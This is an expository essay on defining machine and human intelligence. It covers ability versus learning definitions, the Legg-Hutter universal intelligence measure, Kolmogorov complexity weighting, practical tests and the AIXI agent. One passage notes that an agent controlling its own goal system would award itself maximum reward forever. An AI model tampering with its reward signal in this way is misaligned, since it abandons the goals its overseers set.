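# Defining intelligence: ability across goals or capacity to learn and adapt

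## Two ways to define intelligence

Psychologists try to measure intelligence in people and engineers try to build it into machines, but neither profession has agreed on a definition. Most proposed definitions belong to one of two families. Under an ability definition, intelligence is how well a system achieves its goals across as many kinds of situation as possible, while under a learning definition it is how well the system acquires new abilities and adapts when its circumstances change.

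Two hypothetical systems, an expert and a novice, show how the definitions differ. The expert does a thousand tasks well, from chess to reading X-rays, but cannot learn another. The novice can do nothing when it is first switched on, but it learns any task in an hour. The expert is more intelligent if intelligence means what a system can do today, and the novice is more intelligent if it means the capacity to learn. But if the novice keeps what it learns, it can do everything the expert does after a thousand hours, or about six weeks, and it can then go on to learn more. The novice therefore also ranks higher under an ability definition that counts success over a long enough period, on tasks nobody listed beforehand.

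In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly, while the adult knows more and avoids mistakes that the child will make, including mistakes in reasoning. Although theirs is the best-known definition of intelligence as ability, Legg and Hutter treat this as a question of time scale. They argue that solving a hard problem at once is mostly a matter of experience, and that solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since trying every possible answer can work in the end. That leaves learning and adapting as fast as the problem allows, which someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to learn could also accept. The two sides therefore disagree less than they first seem to, and much of their disagreement is about whether learning is intelligence itself or a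 means to success.

### Seventy definitions

Past definitions are just as mixed. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

Some definitions clearly treat intelligence as ability across goals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems". John McCarthy, another founder, called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The psychologist Robert Sternberg described it as a person's skill in getting whatever they want from life, within a given society. Other definitions clearly treat intelligence as the capacity to learn and adapt. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Roger Schank defined it as "getting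 better over time".

Many definitions of intelligence include both achieving goals and learning or adapting. David Fogel, who worked on evolutionary computation, defined intelligence in terms of adaptive behaviour that meets goals in a range of environments. A statement that 52 experts on intelligence signed in the 1990s lists planning and problem solving alongside learning quickly and learning from experience.

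All 18 definitions from dictionaries and professional bodies mention learning, acquiring knowledge or adapting, so ordinary usage gives the learning family some support. AI researchers left these out most often. Only about a third of their definitions mention any of them, and most of the rest are about goals, success or solving problems. The list dates from 2007, before machine learning came to dominate the field, and a new one might show a different balance.

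Legg and Hutter condensed the collection into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts. They hold that learning and understanding are implicit in it, because an agent without them would fail in most environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, finds two ideas in the phrase. "Achieving goals" is skill at particular tasks, and "a wide range of environments" is generality, which requires learning because nobody can prepare an agent for every task in advance.

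In people, ability across goals and the capacity to learn usually go together. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the skill is decent evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. In that case, Chollet argues, an observer can learn a good deal about the programmers' intelligence from the program's play, but very little about the program's own. This is why the distinction, which dictionaries could safely blur, became a practical problem once there were machines to compare.

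### How to judge a definition

We can't choose between the two definitions by checking which one is true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had the same problem with the word "probability", and in 1950 he set out a method, which he called explication, for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. One of his standard examples, as Brun explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015), is "fish". The everyday concept once included whales and worked well for fishmongers, but biologists needed something closer to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. In Carnap's view, the biologists' concept is better for biology without being the correct one.

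Carnap judged such replacements by four criteria, all matters of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should also be more exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning that researchers can use it to state many general laws. Finally, it should be simple, though simplicity matters mainly when choosing between candidates that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

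In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, applied the four criteria to intelligence. For Wang, similarity means that a definition must fit an ordinary human being, leave room for animals and machines, and exclude a program that only sorts lists. Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo used the same method in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) to look for a definition that fits both people and machines. Chen's extreme example of failing the similarity criterion is to define intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence.

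For the sake of exactness, Wang rules out defining intelligence with words that are just as vague, such as "mind" or "thinking". Chen adds that a word must mean the same thing for a person as for a machine. "Memory" doesn't qualify, because an engineer can install more of it in a computer but not in a person. They also differ on what makes a definition fruitful. Wang, who builds AI systems, wants it to specify which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. Chen requires it to yield a test that is practical to run and whose results carry over to the world outside the test.

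These criteria conflict with one another, and Wang admits that each researcher weighs them according to personal preference. He admires Legg and Hutter's definition for its exactness and simplicity but criticizes it on similarity, because it sets no limit on computation and people do not normally consider it intelligent to work through every possibility. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

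The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one changes the subject. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, that in many cases the vagueness had produced the original puzzle. His work on probability gives some idea of what he meant. He found that people who argued about probability were using one word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and an event's long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both.

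Intelligence could well be another such word. Psychologists already separate fluid intelligence, a general capacity to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and skill. Legg and Hutter say that these correspond to two distinct notions of intelligence. Chen resists the split and wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether the speaker is comparing two people or two machines. He examined six definitions in search of that single meaning.

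| Intelligence as | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Easy to test, with a long record in psychology | A machine may have trained on similar questions; infants and animals cannot take the test |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers measure progress | What counts as complex differs from one solver to the next |
| Maximising reward | Simple, and productive in machine learning | No one can compare a person's inner rewards with a machine's |
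| Adapting to the environment | Simple, and popular among experts | So broad that bacteria may qualify; neglects planning |
| Learning efficiently | Testable, and directs attention to how a system acquires skill | Children would be more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting | Simple and testable | A weather-forecasting system would qualify |

Chen prefers the last of these with an addition: intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. His comparison is useful, but some of his classifications and scores are doubtful. He groups Legg and Hutter with Wang under adaptation, although Wang presents the two definitions as fundamentally different. He also gives the learning-efficiency definition a lower score for simplicity because, he says, it assumes unlimited data and computing power. Chollet, who proposed that definition, holds nearly the opposite.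 He argues that unlimited data lets an engineer "buy" skill for a system, so a fair measure has to set the skill a system gains against the prior knowledge and experience it needed.

The objection about children is harder to dismiss. It repeats Legg and Hutter's question about the child and the adult, and a learning definition seems to give the wrong answer, at least for anyone who would ordinarily call the adult more intelligent.

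### Agents, environments and rewards

An exact definition needs terms that apply equally to a person, a rat and a program. Legg and Hutter took theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The agent chooses actions. Everything outside it is the environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action, the reward being a number between 0 and 1. The two take turns, and their exchange builds up a history of observations, rewards and actions:

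$$o_1 r_1 a_1 \; o_2 r_2 a_2 \; o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action based on this history. The choice may involve chance, so in general a policy gives a probability for each possible action. An environment, written $\mu$, gives a probability for each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The scheme does not depend on what the agent is made of.

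The scheme uses a reward because a tester cannot explain a goal to a rat or to most machines. Animal trainers use food for this purpose, and the scheme uses a number in the same way. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to get more reward. But a tester can set any task by designing an environment that rewards it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. The drawback is that the tester cannot easily separate the agent's ability to work out what the task is from its ability to do it well.

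Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing one earns 50 cents a round on average, and no policy has a higher average.

Now suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up in 81% of rounds and exactly one head in only 18%, so "always guess one" earns an average of 18 cents a round. A policy that keeps a tally and changes its guess when the coins look biased will soon earn close to 81 cents a round. With fair coins, an observer could watch the two policies for a long time and see hardly any difference. The policies differ noticeably only when the fixed policy does not suit the environment.

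### Turing machines and the length of programs

The phrase "a wide range of environments" is vague, so Legg and Hutter make it exact by including every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and giving simpler ones more weight. Both parts of this definition rely on the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It is an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. Such machines can carry out any step-by-step calculation that anyone has managed to specify, and "computable" means that some Turing machine can do the calculation. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape, much as a laptop runs whatever program its owner installs.

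Universal machines also provide a way to measure simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the object written as a string of zeros and ones, $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length, and $U$ is the chosen machine, called the reference machine.

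A program can print a string of a million zeros with a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes only 20 bits, so the string's complexity is tiny compared with its length. There are $2^{1,000,000}$ possible records of a million coin flips, but fewer than $2^{999,990}$ programs shorter than 999,990 bits, and each program prints at most one record. So fewer than one record in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the record. For nearly all the others, the shortest program does little more than copy out the flips.

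A standard test question shows how this relates to intelligence: which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everyone answers 10. Yet the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, and its fifth value is 58. Both rules fit the evidence, but the examiner marks 10 as correct because adding 2 each time is the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter conclude that a preference for simple explanations is part of intelligent behaviour, and they use Kolmogorov complexity to express that preference in a formula.

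No program can calculate the measure for every string, because some candidate programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them, so in practice people can only approximate it. The measure also depends on the reference machine. Switching to another universal machine raises the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter expect this amount to be small for any reasonable machine, but there is no agreed test of what makes a machine reasonable. The change hardly matters for long strings, but it can affect which of two short strings counts as simpler.

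## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments

Expressing "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" as a number requires deciding how to score an agent in one environment, which environments to include, and how much each should count. Legg and Hutter (2005) argued in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* that the range has to be wide because an agent that has to learn cannot fully know its environment in advance.

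### From the phrase to a formula

The formula has no separate symbol for a goal. Legg and Hutter let the environment's rewards set the goal. If a designer built a goal into the agent, a tester could test the agent only on that goal. They allow that an agent might be intelligent without pursuing anything, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would make no practical difference.

An agent's total reward, the obvious score, depends on when the tester stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another experiments for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads after that. If the test never ends, both totals are infinite.

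The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $i$ rounds away by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 100 rounds away counts for about 0.6% of its face value, and the agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this because every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Each value of $\gamma$ would also give a different definition of intelligence, and they wanted one. So they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent stays:

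$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}[\, r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots \,] \le 1$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. Each environment now has its own weighting of rewards over time. One might give a reward of 1/2 for a success in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, while another gives nothing for a thousand rounds and then gives 1.

Apart from that limit, the measure includes every computable environment. Most noncomputable environments have no finite description, so no tester could run them, and most have no pattern for an agent to learn. A computable environment can still involve chance, because the rule "heads half the time" is easy to compute even though no program can predict a typical run of coin tosses.

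There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, because any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, just as each extra toss halves the chance of getting a particular sequence of heads and tails. The reference machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of a longer program, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is then

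$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of all these environments. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that a sensible agent scores higher on average than one that is merely lucky. Imagine that someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You keep the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After twelve rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But suppose the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The sensible player still scores higher on average, because a program for the game in which the pattern continues is shorter than one with an exception at round 13, and the shorter program gives the ordinary game more weight.

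Each environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment can have thousands of intricate rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### A worked example

With just three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, a specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0 in the others gets a total of 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525, which is slightly more. Only the weights change between the rows of this table.

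| Weights of the three environments | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 | 0.500 | 0.413 |
| 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| 7/24 each | 0.292 | 0.525 |

In the second row, the programs for the second and third environments are each one bit longer, which reverses the ranking. The specialist wins whenever its own environment has more than 60% of the total weight, and in the first row that environment has only 57%.

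Real specialists usually do worse than this one because the tasks they master are complex. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score close to 1 in an environment that rewards winning at chess, but that environment has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A learner that also remembers its previous move ranks higher, since it can succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions. One that looks two rounds ahead ranks higher still. It will climb a playground slide for no immediate reward because sliding down brings more reward than resting at the bottom. AIXI, Hutter's incomputable agent, ranks highest.

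Nobody knows where a person would come in this ranking. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human brain is so specialised for its own senses that some learning algorithms might outscore it.

### Should simple environments count for more?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by how well an agent decides across many environments. They object to the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They say "simplicity" is vague and means different things to different people, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning has arguments for preferring simple hypotheses, but these concern how much computation is needed and how well predictions carry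 over to new data, and they do not assume that the truth is simple. Dominitz and Manski also think a scientist need not pick one hypothesis, and can instead report what follows from each plausible one.

Some of this criticism does not apply to the formula. Kolmogorov complexity is exact for a given reference machine, though the choice of machine can change the ranking of agents. The measure also includes every environment instead of picking the simplest. The complaint about foundations is stronger. One could reply that the weights represent importance rather than probability, but would then have to explain why simple environments are more important.

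*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further and holds that simplicity is a property of how something is described, not of what it does. It argues that choosing the simplest policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning from as little data as possible, and that the two tend to go together only because of a third factor. This result concerns the agent's policies, while the formula weights environments, so it undermines the motivation for the measure more than the measure itself.

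Bill Hibbard (2008) raised a different problem in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. Occam's razor favours short answers, but the programs in this formula are the questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so Hibbard wrote that they should arguably count for more. He conceded that with infinitely many environments and a finite total, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero, but this does not require the weight to halve with every bit.

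It also follows that a finite set of environments determines all but a millionth of the score, or all but any smaller fraction one chooses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. An agent that solved only these would outscore one that did reasonably well everywhere, and a genius who was bad at simple things would score poorly.

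Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, consider a similar genius but reach the opposite conclusion. They say we may well question the general intelligence of a brilliant mathematician who can't tie his shoes. They add that complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so the complex ones together have substantial weight.

Which side is right about the weight depends on the reference machine. The 95% estimate assumes a machine on which a one-bit program specifies an environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) measured the spread of program lengths in BF, a programming language with eight commands. After they discarded programs that ran too long or lacked a command to read or write, almost 40% of the remaining programs had ten symbols or fewer, and a good share had 20 or more. There are over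 $10^{18}$ strings of 20 BF commands. Hibbard's point therefore holds for every reference machine, but the finite number of environments need not be small.

Giving all environments equal weight does not solve the problem either. Hibbard considered a finite collection of machines, none of which could return to a state it had left, and gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of internal states. Every agent got the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is an otherwise identical machine that gives 0. The agent cannot tell which of the two it faces until it has acted, and it can never return to that state to use what it learned. In such a collection the past gives no information about the future, so learning is useless. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which some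 critics have used to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their definition because their weights are not equal.

Hibbard's result justifies the simplicity weighting better than Occam's razor does, because a useful measure has to favour environments with some regularity, and short programs tend to produce regular behaviour. The result does not determine how strong this preference should be. Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, so that they resemble the physical world more closely, and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length.

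### Can one number stand for every goal?

Adding up the scores assumes that they are comparable, which *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies as an assumption built into the weights. If the three environments in the worked example were chess, nursing and navigation, it would not be obvious that 0.6 in one was worth as much as 0.6 in another. Legg and Hutter accept that a test might return a list of numbers, depending on one's view of intelligence, but they prefer a single number because it allows a direct comparison between any two agents. However, a single number can hide how agents differ, as in the example, where two agents with almost nothing in common score 0.5 and 0.525.

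The limit on total reward also causes problems. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a game in which a ball appears at random in one of three cells and a robot earns a reward for pressing the matching button. The reward is 1/2 the first time, then 1/4, then 1/8, so the total never exceeds 1. Half of everything the robot can earn depends on its first press. They expect such patterns to be common, since an environment that gives most of its reward later generally needs a longer program and so has less weight. An environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterward also satisfies the limit, although it is useless as a test. Hibbard worried that a few lucky early moves in simple environments could count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones.

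Placing the reward outside the agent also seems odd, since the pain a person feels on touching a hot stove comes from their own nervous system. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate scheme would separate the agent, the environment and a goal system that turns the state of the environment into rewards. But the agent must not control the goal system, or the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. Since the score is the same either way, they treat the goal system as part of the environment for convenience. This answers the philosophical objection but leaves the problem of hasty rewards unsolved.

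### A definition that nobody can compute

No one can calculate an agent's exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, there are infinitely many environments, and the agent stays in each of them forever. The formula also doesn't account for how much computation the agent uses, which Wang and others consider a flaw in the definition itself.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition and a test are different things, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter think it is better to keep the ideal definition and improve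 the tests.

The comparison is fair within limits, but an ideal is useful only if approximations get closer to it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls incomputability "the big crux" but is fairly optimistic about it. The paper argues that the known approximations to AIXI, though still impractical, suggest that the score rises smoothly as suitable algorithms get more computing power and data.

Others replace the infinite sum. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how much energy intelligence uses, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula and substitutes a finite list of tasks, each with a weight for difficulty and a score from 0 to 1. Anyone can compute the result, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights. Legg and Hutter criticised an earlier proposal for requiring the same choice, because deciding which tasks matter, and how much, is one of the central problems in building an intelligence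 test.

### From definition to test

A practical test needs a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. Most of the attempts use an idea from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who added running time to program length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to produce $x$ on the reference machine $U$. A short program no longer counts as simple if it runs for a billion years.

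José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this measure in 1998, before Legg and Hutter's work, in a set of letter puzzles called the C-test. The series *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*, while *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12 and continues with *g*. People's C-test scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that did about as well as people on IQ tests, as *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts. Puzzles of this sort evidently captured only part of intelligence, and they never required anyone to act.

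Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then designed an interactive test for agents of any speed or intelligence. It is an "anytime" test: the examiner can stop it at any point, and the estimate improves the longer it runs. The environments become more or less complex to suit the examinee. Each reward is between −1 and 1, with no cap on the total, and an agent that acts at random should average zero. The agent's actions must also continue to affect its rewards. A draughts position in which every move loses would fail this condition, unless losing slowly scored better than losing quickly.

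Their paper proposed a design, and the first experiments came a year later. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used very small environments with three, six or nine states, in which the good and bad states shifted along a fixed random path. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that the algorithm is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the result came from the environments, because their simple random patterns suit an algorithm better than a person. The choice of environments can evidently decide the result in practice too.

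Games might be a fairer choice, because people designed them to be learnable and they already have scores. Schaul and colleagues proposed sampling games at random from a game-description language, with shorter descriptions coming up more often. The agent would have limited time and would choose when to stop practising and start playing for points. The researchers ran no experiments, and their examples show that the test would depend heavily on the choice of language. The rules of tic-tac-toe take two pages in one language and six lines in another, so the game would be very rare in a test that used the first and common in a test that used the second.

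The closest approximation to the original formula is the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, from Legg and Veness. They used randomly generated BF programs as environments. Each extra bit of length makes a program less likely to be generated, so a plain average of the agent's scores already gives more weight to short programs, and there is no need to calculate each program's complexity. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, treating it as one that would never finish. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would score zero.

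They tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. From lowest to highest score, they were random behaviour, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that models its environment and plans ahead. In shorter trials, scores were lower and MC-AIXI ranked lower, because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Letting it plan for longer consistently raised its score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping after a point.

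This shows that an ordinary computer can approximate the measure and produce a sensible ranking, though only in the sense that the ranking agreed with what the researchers already believed about six fairly similar kinds of program. They tested no people, so Legg and Hutter's guess about humans remained untested. Varying the size and layout of BF's tape didn't change the overall results, but the researchers tried only one language and accept that others could give different results.

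The newest descendant, in *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), uses sequences again. Its reference machine is a language model, and its programs are descriptions in English such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". This changes what counts as simple. The kings and queens of England are a long, irregular list for a minimal Turing machine, but a language model can produce them from a few common words. The difficulty of a puzzle is the size in bits of the smallest hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes in doing so.

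A puzzle must also have only one defensible answer. The sequence *a, b, b, c, c* fails because two rules of about equal simplicity continue it differently. "The *n*th letter *n* times" gives *c* next, while "one *a*, then every letter twice" gives *d*. With a small open model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference machine, 51 of 151 candidate puzzles passed all the checks. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve language models and found that success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The hardest puzzle had a difficulty of 380 bits, and the estimated success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol, fell below one in three at 190 bits. A weak model can therefore help to set and grade questions that much stronger models fail. The formula for difficulty may matter less than it seems, though, since the number of bits for the visible part of the sequence alone gave a correlation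 of −0.68.

This test also drops the weighted sum. Each model's ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the puzzles right, so a large supply of easy questions cannot dominate the result. But like the original C-test, it is passive, so an agent never has to explore or plan. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, graded by how hard the winning strategy is to find rather than, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, by the length of the game's description.

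## AIXI, the agent that scores highest on that measure

Marcus Hutter first described AIXI in 2000, years before he and Legg published their measure. The agent combines two older theories. Decision theory identifies the best action for an agent that knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction predicts data from an unknown source by weighing every program that could have produced them. AIXI uses decision theory to choose its actions, but with Solomonoff's probabilities in place of known ones.

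### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the current round, $m$ is the agent's last round, and $q$ is a program that serves as the environment when run on the reference machine $U$. In each round the agent acts, then receives a percept, which is an observation and a reward.

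The equation is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with the sum over programs on the far right. This sum is computed for a complete history, from the first round to the last, in which everything up to now really happened and the rest is imagined. It adds up the weights, $2^{-\ell(q)}$, of all programs that would return exactly those percepts in response to those actions. AIXI learns by permanently eliminating every program that gets even one past percept wrong. Programs that fit the past but predict different futures all stay in, and the shorter ones count for more. Apart from a constant factor, the total is the probability of the imagined future. Environments that involve chance need no special treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

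The square brackets contain the reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums to their left represent the planning, which starts from the last round. For each possible history, AIXI averages the reward of each final action over the percepts that might follow, and keeps the action with the highest average. It then does the same for the round before, taking into account what it would do in the last one, and works back to the present. Chess programs search in a similar way, but they assume the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, while AIXI averages over replies. With two actions and two possible percepts per round, ten rounds can go in more than a million ways.

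*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI more compactly, as the policy that is optimal in $\xi$, the weighted mixture of all the environments. A policy's Legg-Hutter score is its expected reward in $\xi$. AIXI therefore has the highest score by definition, provided that the agent and the measure use the same reference machine and treat time the same way.

### One decision by hand

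Suppose the agent faces a red button and a green one, and only two programs fit its history. One is 3 bits long and the other 5 bits, so their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$. Dividing each weight by the total gives 0.8 and 0.2.

| Program | Weight | Reward for red | Reward for green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Red has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and green has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. AIXI presses red. Either button will reveal which program is right, so AIXI loses no information by first pressing the one with the higher expected reward.

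The reward is 0. The 3-bit program predicted 0.5, so AIXI discards it, and the weight of the 5-bit program rises from 0.2 to 1. AIXI now presses green and gets a reward of 1.

The full agent would be a little less certain, because other programs would also fit its observations. Perhaps there is an 8-bit program in which red gives no reward the first time and 0.5 from then on, while green never gives any. Its weight is an eighth of the 5-bit program's, so the two would have normalised weights of about 0.11 and 0.89. The agent would still choose green, with an expected reward of about 0.89, compared with 0.06 for red.

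Changing one number in the table, so that red gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, shows how exploring gains value. The agent now learns nothing by pressing red. With one round left, it should still press red, because red's reward is 0.5 and green's expected reward is 0.2. With more rounds left, it can try green once, stay with green if it gives a reward, and go back to red if it doesn't. Over $n$ rounds, the expected total reward of this plan is $0.2n + 0.8 \times 0.5(n-1) = 0.6n - 0.4$, compared with $0.5n$ for pressing red every time.

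| Rounds left | Red every time | Green first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

From five rounds on, AIXI tries green, although it still considers red four times as likely to be the better button. Nobody has to program curiosity into it. *From AGI to ASI* points out that this differs from giving a learning algorithm a bonus for novelty, because AIXI explores only where it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops once it is sure enough.

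### What Hutter proved

The strongest results concern prediction. Solomonoff's mixture gives a probability for each next symbol in a sequence. For any sequence $x$ that a program can generate, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives the bound

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(1 - \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} \ln 2 \cdot K(x)$$

where $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the mixture gave to the symbol that actually came next. If the shortest program for the sequence has 100 bits, the squared shortfalls add up to at most 35 or so over an infinite number of predictions, so they have to shrink towards zero. Similar results hold for sequences that involve chance and for AIXI's predictions about its environment. But AIXI's predictions are only sure to become accurate for the actions it takes. It may remain wrong forever about the ones it never tries.

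No such bound exists for rewards, because an agent that acts can make a mistake it cannot undo. Hutter gives an example with two environments. In one, pressing left in the first round brings a reward of 1 forever and pressing right brings 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. No agent can do well in both. Even when mistakes can be undone, acting can be much harder than predicting. If one of $N$ passwords is correct, an agent may make $N-1$ wrong guesses before finding it, whatever order it tries them in. For a 20-bit password that is about a million, whereas the number of errors in predicting a sequence grows only in proportion to the length of its program.

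Hutter therefore looked for guarantees that an agent could meet. One is Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Another is being self-optimising, meaning that the agent's average reward approaches what it would have earned had it known the environment from the start. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising across a class of environments, then so is the policy that maximises reward in a mixture of that class. The result applies to repeated games, choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, and environments in which the agent can always return to any earlier state.

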